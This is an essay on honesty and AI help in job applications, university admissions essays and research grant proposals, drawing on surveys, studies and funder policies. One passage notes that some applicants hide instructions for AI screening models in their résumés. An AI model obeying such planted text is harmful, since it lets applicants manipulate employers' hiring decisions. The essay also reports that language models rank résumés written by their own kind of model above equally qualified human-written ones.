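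Employers aren't always honest with applicants either. In the Resume Genius survey of 1,500 managers, 64 percent admitted that their company had misrepresented some aspect of a job or the hiring process, most often by understating how difficult the job or team was. This is a weak reason for an applicant to lie in return, because she usually doesn't know which employers are dishonest, and a false claim about her experience also harms honest applicants competing with her.

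### The cost of telling the employer

An applicant could avoid deceiving the employer about authorship by disclosing that she used AI. In *The transparency dilemma* (2025), Schilke and Reimann report 13 experiments on how such disclosure affects trust. Participants judged people, including supervisors, professors, analysts and designers, who either disclosed that they had used AI for a task or said nothing about it. In every experiment, participants placed less trust in those who disclosed AI use.

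Trust fell whether people disclosed their AI use voluntarily or because they had to, and changing the wording of the disclosure didn't remove the effect. Schilke and Reimann explain the effect by legitimacy, since people saw using AI as a less proper way of doing the job. The effect was smaller among people who liked technology and thought AI was accurate, but it didn't disappear. People whose AI use was exposed by someone else lost even more trust than those who disclosed it.

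Reif, Larrick and Soll found a similar penalty in a setting closer to hiring in *Evidence of a social evaluation penalty for using AI* (2025). People judged workers who used AI to be lazier and less competent than workers who had other kinds of help. In one experiment, participants acted as hiring managers. Those who rarely used AI preferred candidates who didn't use it, while frequent users preferred candidates who did. These candidates used AI for their work rather than for their applications, but the result suggests that how much disclosing AI use hurts an applicant depends a good deal on who reads the application.

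Suppose, to use invented numbers, that an applicant has a 20 percent chance of an interview if the employer doesn't learn about the AI help, 15 percent if she discloses it, and 5 percent if the employer finds out some other way. If the chance of exposure is *p*, staying silent gives her an overall chance of 20 − 15*p* percent, which is better than 15 percent when *p* is below one third. An applicant who thinks only about her chances will therefore disclose only when detection is likely enough.

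Employers can change the incentives for disclosing AI use more easily than applicants can. If they ask every applicant how they used AI and promise that help with wording won't count against them, answering honestly is less risky, and anyone who answers falsely is clearly lying. Employers would have to keep that promise, though, and the experiments suggest that readers may trust an applicant less even when disclosure is compulsory. One solution is to hide the answer from whoever scores the application.

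If an employer has no rule about AI use and doesn't ask, an applicant who used an assistant to improve her wording has little duty to disclose it, since most managers in the TopResume survey accept that kind of help. If the employer has asked for her own writing, staying silent misleads the employer about whether the writing is hers. An assistant that knows about such a request should tell her that silence would be misleading, and it shouldn't help her deny using AI if the employer asks.

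### When an AI reads the application

Many applications now go to a language model before any person sees them. In Resume Genius' surveys, the share of managers who use AI to screen résumés and applications rose from 35 percent in 2025 to 58 percent in 2026, although the two surveys are only roughly comparable. A model may give higher scores to the kind of writing that makes human recruiters suspicious.

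In *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (2025), Xu, Li and Jiang had language models compare résumés written by people with versions written by models, controlling for the quality of the content. The models consistently preferred their own versions to the human ones, and often to those of other models. In simulated hiring for 24 occupations, applicants who used the same model as the employer were 23 to 60 percent more likely to be shortlisted than equally qualified applicants who wrote their own résumés. If 10 in 100 applicants who wrote their own were shortlisted, 12 to 16 in 100 of those who used the employer's model would be.

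The disadvantage for people who wrote their own résumés was largest in business fields such as sales and accounting. Simple countermeasures aimed at the models' ability to recognise their own writing cut the bias by more than half. The simulations assume the employer uses a single model without these countermeasures, and real screening systems may work differently. Pagan and colleagues also found that AI evaluators favour applications written by certain models, so an applicant's chances can depend on which assistant they use, even if every candidate uses one.

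Some applicants go further and hide instructions for the screening model in their résumés, which is an attempt to manipulate the employer's decision rather than a way of presenting themselves.

An applicant who has an assistant reword a true résumé does nothing of that kind, even if she hopes the new style will get a higher score from the screening model. She gains an advantage that has nothing to do with her ability, but the employer is at fault for using that model to read résumés. She also faces a dilemma that honesty can't solve. If she writes the résumé herself, the software may rank her lower, and if she uses the assistant, the manager who reads the shortlist may take her for a fake.

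## University application essays and the rule that the work be one's own

Employers often don't specify who must write a cover letter, but many universities make applicants sign a statement about who wrote their application. More than a million students a year use the Common App, an online form that many American universities share, according to Tech & Learning's *AI-Generated Essays On The Rise In College Applications*. Each applicant certifies that the whole application is "my own work, factually true, and honestly presented". An applicant who signs this when an AI assistant wrote her essay has lied to the university, even if every sentence in the essay is accurate.

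### What readers want from the essay

Universities already have an applicant's grades and often her test scores. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (Isley, Gaebler and Goel, 2026) describes the essay as a way for applicants to show writing ability, motivation and fit with a programme. The Hedgehog Review (2021) cites surveys of American universities in which the share giving the essay "considerable importance" rose from 14 percent in 1993 to 23 percent in 2018. Selective universities relied on the essay far more than others.

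Applicants to British universities write a narrower essay, a personal statement about their chosen course, and submit it through UCAS, the central application service. For 2026 entry, UCAS replaced the single open statement with three questions, the first of which asks why the applicant wants to study the subject.

American essays are usually more personal, and the reader learns a lot from what the applicant notices. Suppose two students each spent a summer working in an uncle's garage. One writes about diagnosing a faulty gearbox and the other about customers who couldn't pay. If an assistant chose the second student's topic and decided what the customers had taught her, the reader is mistaken about how she thinks as well as how she writes. Even if she sincerely agrees with the assistant's conclusion, the reader wanted to know whether she would have reached it herself, which is harder than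 agreeing with it.

### What applicants sign

The Common App's fraud policy covers both human and AI ghostwriters. Brown University's *Integrity in the Application Process* quotes its definition of fraud, which includes "intentionally misrepresenting" as one's own original work another person's thoughts, language or experiences, or "the substantive content or output of an artificial intelligence platform, technology, or algorithm". A corrected comma is hardly substantive, a paragraph clearly is, and an outline could be argued either way. The penalties in the signed statement include losing an offer of a place, expulsion and revocation of a degree.

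UCAS applicants declare that their statement hasn't been copied or provided from another source, including AI software. UCAS's *A guide to using AI and ChatGPT with your personal statement* warns that submitting all or a large part of an AI-written statement as one's own "could be considered cheating". UCAS compares statements with one another and may notify universities when parts match. Yet the guide recommends Microsoft Copilot partly because it can write a first draft of a paragraph from a few bullet points. A student who followed that advice and kept the paragraph would have trouble making the declaration honestly.

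Individual universities add their own rules. Brown forbids applicants to use AI "under any circumstances in conjunction with application content", except to review spelling and grammar. The University of Notre Dame bars material that AI has "generated, drafted, or substantially written". Northwestern University expects an application to reflect the student's own thoughts and experiences, but its *Artificial Intelligence and Admission* calls AI a potentially powerful tool, particularly for students whose schools offer little help with applications. The public policy master's programme that Isley and colleagues studied overhauled its whole admissions process in 2025 after seeing their results.

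The rules can also differ between documents in a single application. Cardiff University's *Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) in the Admissions Process* lets applicants use AI to help generate a CV, but requires them to acknowledge any AI-generated content in a research proposal.

The table compares the three rules for common kinds of help. It takes Brown's wording literally.

| Help from an assistant | Common App | UCAS | Brown |
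|---|---|---|---|
| Suggesting topics | Unclear | Allowed | Forbidden |
| Suggesting a structure | Unclear | Allowed | Forbidden |
| Commenting on a draft | Probably allowed if the student does the rewriting | Allowed | Forbidden, except on spelling and grammar |
| Correcting spelling and grammar | Probably allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Rephrasing sentences | Depends on how much | Allowed if the meaning stays the same | Forbidden |
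| Writing the essay | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden |

All three rules forbid an assistant to write the essay but allow it to check spelling. They differ on whether it may suggest ideas or give feedback. Brown's rule is the simplest to state, but nobody can tell from an essay whether its topic came from a chatbot or a conversation at dinner. Brown asks school counsellors to confirm a few details for a random sample of admitted students. This could expose an invented prize, but a counsellor usually won't know who wrote the essay.

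Applicants may also struggle to find out which rule applies. Thacker (2026) reports in *Every College Uses the Common App. Most Ignore Its AI Rules* that only 32 of 174 universities refer to the Common App's rule on AI. The count comes from GradPilot, a company that sells essay reviews. The Common App investigates allegations of fraud but leaves much of the checking to the universities.

### How AI essays differ from students' essays

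In *Poor Alignment and Steerability of Large Language Models* (2025), Lee, Alvero, Joachims and Kizilcec of Cornell compared essays by about 30,000 applicants to a selective university with essays that eight language models wrote in answer to the same questions. In vocabulary and sentences, each model's essays were distinct from the students' and more like one another than the students' essays were. Even a university that ignored authorship may therefore learn less from AI essays about what sets applicants apart.

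The researchers also gave the models details about each applicant, including sex, race, home location and whether the applicant's parents had gone to university. This barely helped, and the resulting essays still resembled the ones written without these details more than they resembled essays by real students from the same groups.

By default, AI models tend to write like privileged applicants. *Algorithmic Tradeoffs, Applied NLP, and the State-of-the-Art Fallacy* (2025) describes software trained to guess an applicant's background from an essay. The software attributed 74 to 90 percent of AI-written essays, depending on the model, to students with university-educated parents. It also attributed most of them to private-school students, although 85 percent of the real applicants had gone to public high schools.

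These results concern demographic labels, and a model that knows only that an applicant is a first-generation student from Texas has no particular memories to write about. In Advancing Access' *My experience of using Chat GPT to write a UCAS Personal Statement*, an adviser reports that ChatGPT made up "a whole statement full of lies" when he simply asked for one, but drafted something personal when it first asked a lot of relevant questions. So an assistant can probably write a distinctive essay if the student supplies the material, but it would still not be her own work.

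### How many applicants use AI anyway

Isley and colleagues studied 7,462 applications to a public policy programme from 2020 to 2025. Each applicant wrote five essays and signed a statement that they had received no prohibited writing or translation help. From 2023 the statement also ruled out generative AI. In the 2025 cycle, 56 percent of applicants submitted at least one essay that the detector GPTZero classified, with high confidence, as mainly AI-written. The figure was 69 percent for international applicants and 39 percent for Americans.

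False alarms can't explain much of this, because the detector flagged almost no essays from before ChatGPT. But its "AI written" category includes text that a person wrote and an AI then rewrote. Some of the 56 percent may have drafted their own essays and had an assistant improve the English. They would still have broken the programme's rule, but they would have misled readers about less of the work than someone who typed a one-sentence prompt and submitted the result.

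The essays improved after ChatGPT came out, mostly in grammar, style and clarity, and especially among international applicants. Even so, using AI seems to have hurt applicants' chances. Isley and colleagues compared otherwise similar applicants from the 2023 and 2024 cycles and estimated that each AI-written essay lowered the chance of admission by 1.5 percentage points. AI users sent 2.3 such essays on average, for a total loss of about 3.5 points. Among applicants whose essays were also equally good, the loss was about 6 points, so better writing made up for only part of it. The comparison drew on hundreds of facts about each applicant, but AI users may have differed in some way not recorded in their files.

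The penalty probably came from readers' suspicions, since the programme had not screened essays with a detector or set out to punish AI use. Isley and colleagues asked five admissions officers to rate up to 100 essays each, half of them probably AI-written. Given one AI-written and one human essay, an officer would find the AI-written one more suspicious about 70 percent of the time. The officers also gave lower marks to essays they suspected, even after the researchers controlled for writing quality. Some applicants who had followed the rule must have lost marks because a reader wrongly suspected them of using AI.

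Figures for undergraduate applicants are lower. In a 2024 survey that Isley and colleagues cite, 30 percent of college applicants said they had used AI to help with their personal essays, and a fifth of those, or about 6 percent of all applicants, had used it to produce a final draft. The share is probably higher now, since the survey is two years old and relied on teenagers to report their own use.

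### Whether free help makes admissions fairer

Wealthy families bought help with application essays long before ChatGPT. Crimson Education's *How Top Admissions Consultants Help Students Convey Their Most Authentic Self* cites a survey of students admitted to Princeton's Class of 2028, in which nearly a quarter of all respondents and over 32 percent of those from independent schools had used outside consultants. Crimson sells such services and wants them to look normal, but Princeton's students have little reason to exaggerate. *Who Uses ChatGPT for College Essays?* (Thacker, 2026) gives a consultant's price as $349 an hour. A student who can't pay that can discuss her essay with an AI assistant for free, and it seems unfair to call her a cheat without mentioning her classmate's consultant.

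One applicant's undisclosed help from a consultant doesn't make another's undisclosed use of AI honest. The Common App's definition of fraud already covers an essay written by a consultant. North Carolina State University has applicants sign a statement that their materials were not created "by another person or by a generative artificial intelligence system", according to GradPilot's *AI Attestation in College Applications*. A poor student who submits an AI-written essay also competes with other poor students who wrote their own.

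But the same rule can affect applicants unequally, because software can often recognise a chatbot's prose, while no program can recognise a consultant's. Anderson, who teaches writing to low-income applicants who are the first in their families to go to university, argues in *AI Literacy and the New Admissions Disadvantage* (2026) that admissions offices should be open about how they use AI detection. Otherwise, students with well-connected advisers will have a better idea of what is safe.

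The best evidence on unequal treatment comes from *The Digital Divide in Generative AI*, in which Lee, Borchers and colleagues (2026) analysed 81,663 applications to a selective American university from 2020 to 2024. They counted applicants as poorer if the university had waived their application fee. To estimate AI use, they compared the words in each essay with those in two collections, one of students' essays from before ChatGPT and one that GPT-4o wrote. Each essay received a score from 0 to 1, roughly the share of its text that looks AI-written.

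In the 2024 cycle, the average Cornell score, which measures how much AI-like text an essay contains, was 0.10 for poorer applicants and 0.08 for the rest. Both groups had scored about 0.03 to 0.05 before ChatGPT could have affected the essays, so roughly half of the 2024 figure may be background error. Poorer applicants were more likely to score high (23 percent against 19 percent), although about 40 percent of each group had no detectable AI text. By contrast, in a survey that Thacker cites, 22 percent of students from families earning under $50,000 had used AI on their essays, compared with 40 percent of those from families earning $75,000 to $100,000. The survey counted anyone who had used AI, however much they used it, so poorer students may be less likely to use AI but rely on it more when they do.

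Applicants with higher scores did worse in both groups, and the link was about twice as strong for poorer ones. A score of 0.13 went with 22 percent lower odds of success for a poorer applicant and 11 percent lower odds for a richer one with similar grades and test results. (Lee and colleagues counted a place on the waiting list as a success.) The gap between the groups is smaller in percentage points. Applied to each group's average success rate, those figures lower a poorer applicant's chance from 12.3 to about 9.8 percent and a richer applicant's from 26.3 to about 24.0 percent. Both lose about two and a half points, which is a larger share of the poorer applicant's initial chance.

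The gap in success rates between richer and poorer applicants widened from 10.7 to 14.0 points after ChatGPT's release. Lee and colleagues suggest that readers judge AI-like prose differently depending on who sent it, so a polished essay may look odd in an application from a struggling school but unremarkable in one from an expensive school. They can't show that this caused the wider gap, because universities were also changing their rules on test scores and adapting to a Supreme Court ruling on race in admissions.

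Unequal enforcement is a good argument against the way universities apply the rule, but a weak one for signing a false statement, and on this evidence a student who signs one is likely to hurt her own chances. She would gain more from a rule that lets an assistant ask questions and comment on drafts, as an honest consultant does. The University of Derby's *How to use AI in your personal statement* recommends this kind of use. It tells students to have the AI act as a careers adviser, for example, and to write the final words themselves. Brown's rule is hard to defend on this point because, read literally, it denies a poor student an assistant's comments on her essay but has no similar ban on a tutor's comments.

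### An essay about a father's death

A 17-year-old pastes a Common App question into an assistant with these notes: "dad died last feb, cancer. looked after my brother a lot after. want to do biology." She asks for a finished 650-word essay and says she can't face writing it.

Her notes are all true, and she has a better reason than most for wanting help. The assistant can also see which form the essay is for. It could answer: "I'm sorry about your dad. You'll have to sign that this essay is your own work, so I shouldn't write it for you, but I can help you write it. Do you want to write about him, or do you feel you have to?"

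The last question matters because some students think a university expects to hear about the worst thing that has happened to them. If she wants to write about him, the assistant can ask what she remembers from the first few weeks. She says he had cooked meals for the freezer and labelled each tub with a day, and that her brother refused to eat the last one, which is still there. The assistant can tell her that this is the most vivid thing she has mentioned and suggest that she write down what happened without trying to make it sound like an essay. If typing is the obstacle, she can say it aloud and have the assistant transcribe her exact words.

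Her first draft ends, "Losing my father taught me the true value of resilience." A tempting response would be to offer her a better sentence. Under a rule against drafting, a comment is more useful:

> Only you could have written the part about the freezer, but the last sentence is generic. Did you treat your brother differently after he refused that meal? If not, you could end the essay at the tub.

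She now has to decide what the tub meant, which is what the reader hopes to learn. The assistant can correct her spelling at the end.

How much of this is allowed depends on where she is applying. The main Common App essay goes to every university she applies to through the form, so the strictest university's rule limits the help she can get with it. UCAS would accept all of these steps in a personal statement. On a literal reading, even the comment about her last sentence breaks Brown's rule. The assistant should ask where she is applying and tell her about any such restriction before she shows it a draft. She could then take the draft to a teacher and use the assistant only for spelling.

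#### If the assistant does not know the rule

Suppose she writes only, "Write 600 words in the first person about my dad dying of cancer." She might want a eulogy, a post for a memorial page or something to keep. The assistant has no reason to suspect her of cheating, and a refusal would be cruel. It would ask what the piece is for, since a eulogy is written differently from a letter to a friend. If she says the piece is for a funeral, the assistant should write it.

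If she says the essay is for a university but doesn't name one, she will probably have to sign something like the Common App's statement. The assistant should tell her this and ask which rules apply. Meanwhile, it can start on the questions about her father. If she replies that her university allows AI drafts, the assistant can take her word for it and write one.

An assistant that does write the essay may have too few details to fill 600 words. As with the essay about the grandfather's bakery, it should ask the applicant what else she remembers or write something shorter, rather than make up a hospital scene.

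## Grant proposals and funders' limits on AI writing

Research funders read a proposal mainly to decide whether the proposed work is worth paying for, whereas universities read an essay to learn about the applicant. Most of the proposed work hasn't happened yet, so funders expect some optimism. They also expect the idea to be the applicant's own, and several have published rules on how much of a proposal an AI assistant may write.

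### What a proposal asserts

Suppose a sleep researcher wants to test whether glasses that block blue light help night-shift nurses sleep during the day. In her proposal, she reports a small pilot study, lists the trials her team has run, says that nobody has tested the glasses on nurses, and promises to recruit 72 nurses in six months. A reviewer could check what she says about her results, her team and earlier research, but nobody can yet check whether she will keep the promise. If she recruits only 50 nurses, that doesn't necessarily mean she lied.

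By making the promise, the applicant still implies that she now intends to do the work and has reason to think she can. If she recruited 12 nurses for the pilot in one month, 72 in six months is a reasonable forecast. If she never asked how many nurses at the hospital work nights, she is careless, and the forecast resembles what Saul calls a negligent falsehood. If the hospital has already refused to let her recruit there, she is misrepresenting her position, even though the promise is about the future. An optimistic forecast is a misrepresentation when the applicant doesn't believe it or hides a fact that makes it unlikely.

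Review panels also give applicants a reason to overstate their early results. In *AI exposes what grant review really measures*, Trattner and LaRosa (2026) imagine two researchers. One wants to study AI news systems in a language with few speakers and has no dataset. The other wants to study an English-language system and already has preliminary results. A panel could reasonably call the English project more feasible, but Trattner and LaRosa argue that if panels keep deciding this way, the smaller language will stay poorly studied "because it was poorly studied before". An applicant with thin pilot data knows that she may lose the grant if she describes them plainly.

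A claim of originality can mean that nobody has done the work before, or that the applicants thought of it themselves. The second is a claim of authorship, but of the idea rather than the wording.

### The NIH notice of July 2025

The National Institutes of Health (NIH) is the US government's main funder of medical research. In notice NOT-OD-25-132, NIH (2025) announced that it would not regard an application as the applicants' original idea if AI had "substantially developed" all or any section of it. NIH's *Apply Responsibly* (2025), a shorter explanation for researchers, adds that NIH will not consider such applications. The policy took effect with applications due on September 25, 2025.

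NIH acted because some principal investigators, the scientists who lead projects, had begun submitting far more applications than usual. It had evidence that AI tools had enabled investigators to submit more than 40 different ones in a single round. The notice also limits each principal investigator to six applications per calendar year, counting new applications, renewals, resubmissions and revisions, but not training or conference grants. The limit affects few people, since only 1.3 percent of applicants submitted more than six in 2024. It is easy to enforce because NIH can count applications without judging who wrote them.

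The ban on AI-developed applications is much harder to apply, because the notice doesn't define "substantially developed". NIH accepts AI help with "limited aspects" of an application, such as reducing paperwork, while an application that a chatbot wrote from a one-line prompt clearly breaks the rule. Cases between these extremes depend on whether the rule is about ideas or text.

Suppose the sleep researcher dictates her own study design and an AI assistant turns it into six pages, writing nearly every sentence. A colleague asks an assistant to suggest untested treatments for tired nurses, picks one and writes the proposal himself. NIH's stated concern for original ideas counts more heavily against the colleague, but detection software is more likely to flag the sleep researcher because it examines wording.

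NIH says it will use "the latest technology" to detect AI-generated applications. If it finds AI use after awarding a grant, it may refer the case to the Office of Research Integrity, which oversees misconduct cases in research funded by the US health department. Meanwhile, NIH may refuse to cover costs, withhold future awards, or suspend or end the grant. The notice doesn't name the software, set a threshold or describe how an applicant could contest a mistaken flag. With tens of thousands of applications in a round, even a detector with a low false positive rate would wrongly flag some of them.

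### Guidance and enforcement in 2026

In May 2026, NIH and ORI staff published reminders about AI and research integrity. NIH (2026) lists practices it may treat as misconduct, including presenting AI-generated data or non-existent references as real and using AI tools to copy substantial amounts of text without disclosure. It allows researchers to edit or polish text with AI where the relevant policies permit this, and advises them to describe clearly how they used AI.

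That advice is awkward for anyone who used AI heavily, because an honest description could give NIH the evidence to reject the application. The rule is less likely to count against someone who used AI only to correct her English, although Schilke and Reimann's experiments suggest that reviewers might trust her less if she discloses it.

ORI followed with guidance on August 14, saying that a university needs evidence beyond an AI detector's result to prove misconduct. That protects researchers from a formal finding based on a detector alone, but it doesn't clearly prevent NIH from turning away an application because software flagged it.

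*The Research Integrity Challenge Behind ORI's New AI Guidance*, an analysis by the consulting firm Ankura, says that disclosing AI use may help a researcher's defence but doesn't rule out a finding of misconduct. It also says that an invented citation may not count as fabrication, which legally concerns data or results, unless the references are themselves the data, as in a literature review. NIH's warning in May that fake references "could constitute data fabrication" therefore applies more narrowly than applicants might think.

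It is hard to tell how strictly NIH enforces the ban. In its May reminders, NIH says only that it has "occasionally observed challenges" with AI tools, and it doesn't say how many applications it has rejected.

The total number of applications has kept rising despite the yearly limit. NIH's *Continuation of Modifications to Peer Review Practices* (2026) reports a record 33,640 applications for the May 2026 funding round. More than 35,000 were already under review for January 2027, before the deadlines for small business grants. NIH does not say how much AI contributed to the increase. To handle the increase, most review committees will discuss only 30 to 35 percent of applications instead of about half. Applications ranked in the middle third can still win funding without discussion, so the three assigned reviewers may be the only ones who could catch an exaggerated claim in one of them.

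Researchers looking for newer rules may also need to search for "Super Intelligence" or "SI", the terms federal documents now use for AI under an executive order described in NIH's *USG Policy for the use of Super Intelligence* (2026).

### How other funders treat AI help

The National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds most other fields of American science, has no comparable ban. NSF's *Notice to Research Community* (2023) encourages applicants to say whether and how they used generative AI, and holds them responsible for the accuracy and authenticity of everything they submit. A footnote extends the policy to any content the applicant didn't develop, so it also covers a human ghostwriter's work. A new edition of NSF's proposal guide may change this policy. FASEB's *Washington Update* reports that a draft revision was open for comment until August 24, 2026.

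British funders give more detail. The Research Funders Policy Group's *Funders joint statement*, revised in June 2026, gives the shared position of seven organisations, including Cancer Research UK, the Royal Society and UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the main public funder. It lets applicants use AI to translate, improve their English, compare literature, write an abstract and help develop hypotheses. They may not use it to invent data, qualifications or references, or to generate an application or a section of one "without human involvement".

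UKRI's *Use of generative artificial intelligence in application preparation and assessment* distinguishes substantive from minimal use of AI. Applicants should be open about substantive use, such as help with hypotheses or an abstract, but they needn't mention translation or language editing. UKRI promises that this information will not affect the assessment, and it forbids assessors to speculate about whether an applicant used AI. UKRI may reject the application, end the funding or ban the person from applying again, possibly permanently, if it learns that an institution has upheld a misconduct allegation. Wellcome's *Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence (AI) in our grant application process* goes further than the joint statement and requires applicants to declare AI use, with some exceptions.

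The European Research Council (ERC) has the shortest rule. It recognises that researchers regularly get help from AI and from other people to find ideas, search the literature and revise text, but says that authors still have "full and sole authorship responsibilities" (ERC, 2023, last updated March 2026).

| Funder | What it forbids | Disclosure | Who is responsible |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | Applications or sections that AI "substantially developed" | Advised | The researchers, and the institution that receives the grant |
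| NSF | Research misconduct, with or without AI | Encouraged | The applicants |
| UKRI | Generating an application or a section without human involvement | Expected for substantive use | The applicants |
| ERC | Misconduct, with no separate ban on AI writing | Not mentioned in its position | The author alone |

The colleague who got his idea from an assistant could therefore apply to UKRI if he disclosed this, but NIH might decide that the idea wasn't his. The ERC comes closest to the view that an assistant is the user's pen, since it treats AI like any other help and holds the author responsible for the result.

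UKRI handles disclosure best, because it promises applicants that being truthful about their use of AI won't count against them. But its "without human involvement" test is very easy to pass, since someone who reads an AI-written proposal and changes one sentence has arguably been involved. NIH's rule is better at excluding proposals that nobody thought hard about, but it leaves honest applicants less sure of what they may do.

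### Traces of AI in federal proposals

The best evidence on how AI affects proposals comes from Qian, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *The Rise of Large Language Models*. They obtained about 1,600 NSF and 4,100 NIH proposals from two large American research universities, including unfunded ones, which outsiders rarely see. They also analysed the public summaries of 57,000 NSF and 74,000 NIH grants. The projects had start dates from 2021 to 2025, so the proposals almost certainly predate NIH's ban.

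Qian and colleagues estimated AI use from the vocabulary of each project's abstract. They took 6,000 abstracts per agency from 2021, before ChatGPT, and had GPT-3.5 reduce each one to bullet points and expand it again. They could then compare how often each word appeared in the human sentences and in the rewritten ones. For a single word, the calculation rests on this equation, in which α is the share of sentences that AI has modified:

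share of sentences with the word = (1 − α) × human rate + α × AI rate

Suppose "pivotal" appears in 1 percent of human sentences and 11 percent of AI sentences. If it appears in 2 percent of the sentences in a new batch of abstracts, α is 10 percent, because 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 11 = 2. The real method uses many words and finds the α that fits them best.

Estimated AI use rose sharply at both agencies starting in 2023. The abstracts fell into two groups, one with almost no sign of AI and one in which AI had modified an estimated 10 to 15 percent of sentences, or one or two in an abstract of 12.

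Qian and colleagues then asked whether AI use went with less distinctive projects. They used a program to represent the meaning of each abstract as a list of numbers, then measured how far it was from everything the same agency had funded the year before. Among grants by the same investigator, those that showed more AI use were closer to recently funded work. An increase in AI use from the 25th to the 75th percentile went with a drop in distinctiveness of about five places out of 100 at NSF and about four at NIH.

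Similar wording alone probably doesn't explain this result. When GPT-3.5 rewrote the old abstracts, their distinctiveness barely changed, which suggests that the projects themselves had become more alike. But researchers may turn to AI when they are proposing safe projects anyway, in which case AI didn't make the projects safer.

NIH proposals with high AI use were also about four percentage points more likely to be funded than proposals by the same investigator with less AI use. There was no clear link at NSF. NIH grants with more signs of AI led to about 5 percent more publications in their first year or two, but there was no clear increase in papers among the 5 percent most cited in their fields. Qian and colleagues suggest that NIH reviewers may reward projects that look easy to carry out, and that AI may help applicants present their projects that way, but they didn't test this explanation.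 In the public policy programme studied by Isley and colleagues, by contrast, AI-written essays seemed to hurt applicants.

These estimates cover abstracts rather than full proposals, and the data on success come from only two universities. A short abstract contains few words to count, so a score for one applicant is much less reliable than an average over thousands. The link with distinctiveness was no longer statistically significant when Qian and colleagues used text rewritten by Google's Gemini instead of GPT-3.5 as the comparison. Because the AI sentences in the comparison were rewritten human abstracts, a high score can't show whether AI suggested the idea or only reworded it, so the method can't identify the applications that NIH wants to exclude.

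Application numbers are even weaker evidence about AI. Research POP's *ERC Starting Grant Applications Rise by 60%* (2026), which summarises a report in Nature, reports that 7,710 early-career researchers applied in the ERC's latest round, up from 4,807. With at most 373 grants available, the expected success rate fell from 8.8 to 4.8 percent. AI has made proposals easier to write, but the ERC had also widened eligibility from 2–7 years after a doctorate to 0–10 years. That change can't explain why applications for established researchers' grants rose 37 percent between 2024 and 2026, according to The Brussels Times' *EU research grant applications surge 60% amid €594m funding limit* (2026). If AI accounts for part of the increase, funders face the same problem as employers on Freelancer.com, because a fluent proposal no longer shows that someone spent weeks on it.

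### Research misconduct and false claims

An exaggerated proposal can have more serious legal consequences than an exaggerated résumé. The US health department's rules define research misconduct as fabrication, falsification or plagiarism in proposing research as well as in doing it. According to Ankura, a finding of misconduct requires evidence that the person more likely than not departed significantly from accepted practice, and did so intentionally, knowingly or recklessly. Honest errors and differences of opinion don't count as misconduct.

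Researchers can't excuse misconduct by blaming an AI assistant. Ohio State's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Research Guidelines* quote NSF's definition, which covers misconduct committed "through the use or assistance of other persons, entities, or tools", including AI. A researcher who recklessly submits figures that an assistant made up could therefore be guilty of misconduct even though she didn't invent them herself.

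Falsification also includes leaving out data or results so that the record misrepresents the research. A scientist who drops four patients who got worse from her pilot study has falsified it, even though a job applicant may usually leave a bad year off her résumé. ORI found that Daniel Andrade, formerly of the University of Oklahoma Health Sciences Center, had committed misconduct in research he included in two grant applications. AcademicJobs reports that one of the applications proposed using particles in the blood to diagnose cancer.

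Such findings are rare. The Scientist's *US Office of Research Integrity Reported Just Two Misconduct Cases in 2025* (2025) put the usual number at about ten a year and linked the drop to scrutiny of staff cuts and leadership changes at ORI.

Universities have more to fear from the False Claims Act, which penalises anyone who knowingly makes a false claim for federal money. "Knowingly" includes reckless disregard for the truth. The government can recover three times its loss, plus a penalty for each false claim, and private citizens who know of a fraud can sue on its behalf and keep part of the money.

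In March 2019 the US Justice Department announced that Duke University would pay $112.5 million to settle such a case. A former employee, Joseph Thomas, had alleged that applications and progress reports for 30 federal grants relied on data that a research technician had falsified or made up. Thomas received $33.75 million, or 30 percent. Because of the settlement, no court decided whether Duke was liable.

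A broken promise can also lead to liability if a researcher misreports how the work has gone. In *United States ex rel. Feldman v. van Gorp*, a jury found a professor and Cornell University's medical college liable over applications to renew a grant for HIV research training. The programme had largely trained its fellows in other things. In 2012 a federal appeals court let the government recover damages based on everything it had paid on the renewals, without deducting the value of the training the fellows did receive. Andrewes, the hospice director, got credit for the value of his work, but the court in *van Gorp* reasoned that the government had not received what it paid for.

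### Describing a pilot study of twelve people

The sleep researcher tested the blue-blocking glasses on 12 nurses before writing her proposal. Each nurse wore them for two weeks and ordinary glasses for another two, in random order. The nurses slept an average of 18 minutes longer per day with the blue-blocking glasses, but the result was not statistically significant (p = 0.11). If the glasses did nothing, chance would produce a difference at least that large about 11 percent of the time, and researchers usually want that figure below 5 percent. The 95 percent confidence interval, the range of effects reasonably compatible with the data, runs from 5 minutes less sleep to 41 minutes more.

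She gives an AI assistant these figures and asks it to describe the pilot data as "robust". The word doesn't fit the data, either in the statistical sense of holding up under different methods or assumptions or in the sense most other readers would understand, which is "strong".

Reviewers assess evidence for a living and could easily take the word as a claim about her evidence, though she might call it puffery. If she includes the sample size and confidence interval next to it, they can correct for the exaggeration, and the word mainly makes her look careless. If she leaves those figures out, they may conclude that she has good evidence that the glasses work. One adjective would probably not lead to a misconduct finding, but omitting the figures that contradict it brings her closer to falsification.

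The assistant can tell her in a sentence that reviewers will probably read "robust" as a claim the data don't support. It should then ask what else the pilot showed. She replies that all 12 nurses finished the study, that she recruited them in a month, and that the smallest gain she would consider worthwhile is 15 minutes. It could offer her this:

> In our pilot study, twelve night-shift nurses slept an average of 18 minutes longer per day when they wore the glasses (95% confidence interval: −5 to 41 minutes). The study was too small to show whether the glasses work, but we recruited the nurses within a month and all twelve completed it. We now propose a trial of 72 nurses. If 63 complete it, the trial will have a 90 percent chance of detecting a gain of 15 minutes.

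The new version is persuasive because it presents the uncertainty as the reason to fund the trial. If the pilot with 12 nurses had settled the question, she would have little need to study 72. The new version also emphasizes that the pilot showed she can recruit nurses and keep them in the study, and panels care about feasibility.

The sample size of 63 nurses assumes that the effect varies between nurses about as much as it did in the pilot, where the standard deviation was 36 minutes. Twelve people give only a rough estimate of that variation, so the assistant should suggest that a statistician check the calculation. If the calculation is weak, presenting the sample size as sound would be another exaggeration.

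The applicant may object that her rivals will call their pilot data robust and that reviewers discount modest language. That argument is weaker here than for résumés, because a reviewer who sees the confidence interval doesn't have to guess how much to discount. If she wants a more positive word, "encouraging" is an opinion she can honestly hold, as long as the figures stay in. If she insists on "robust" without the figures, the assistant should decline to write that sentence and leave the choice to her.

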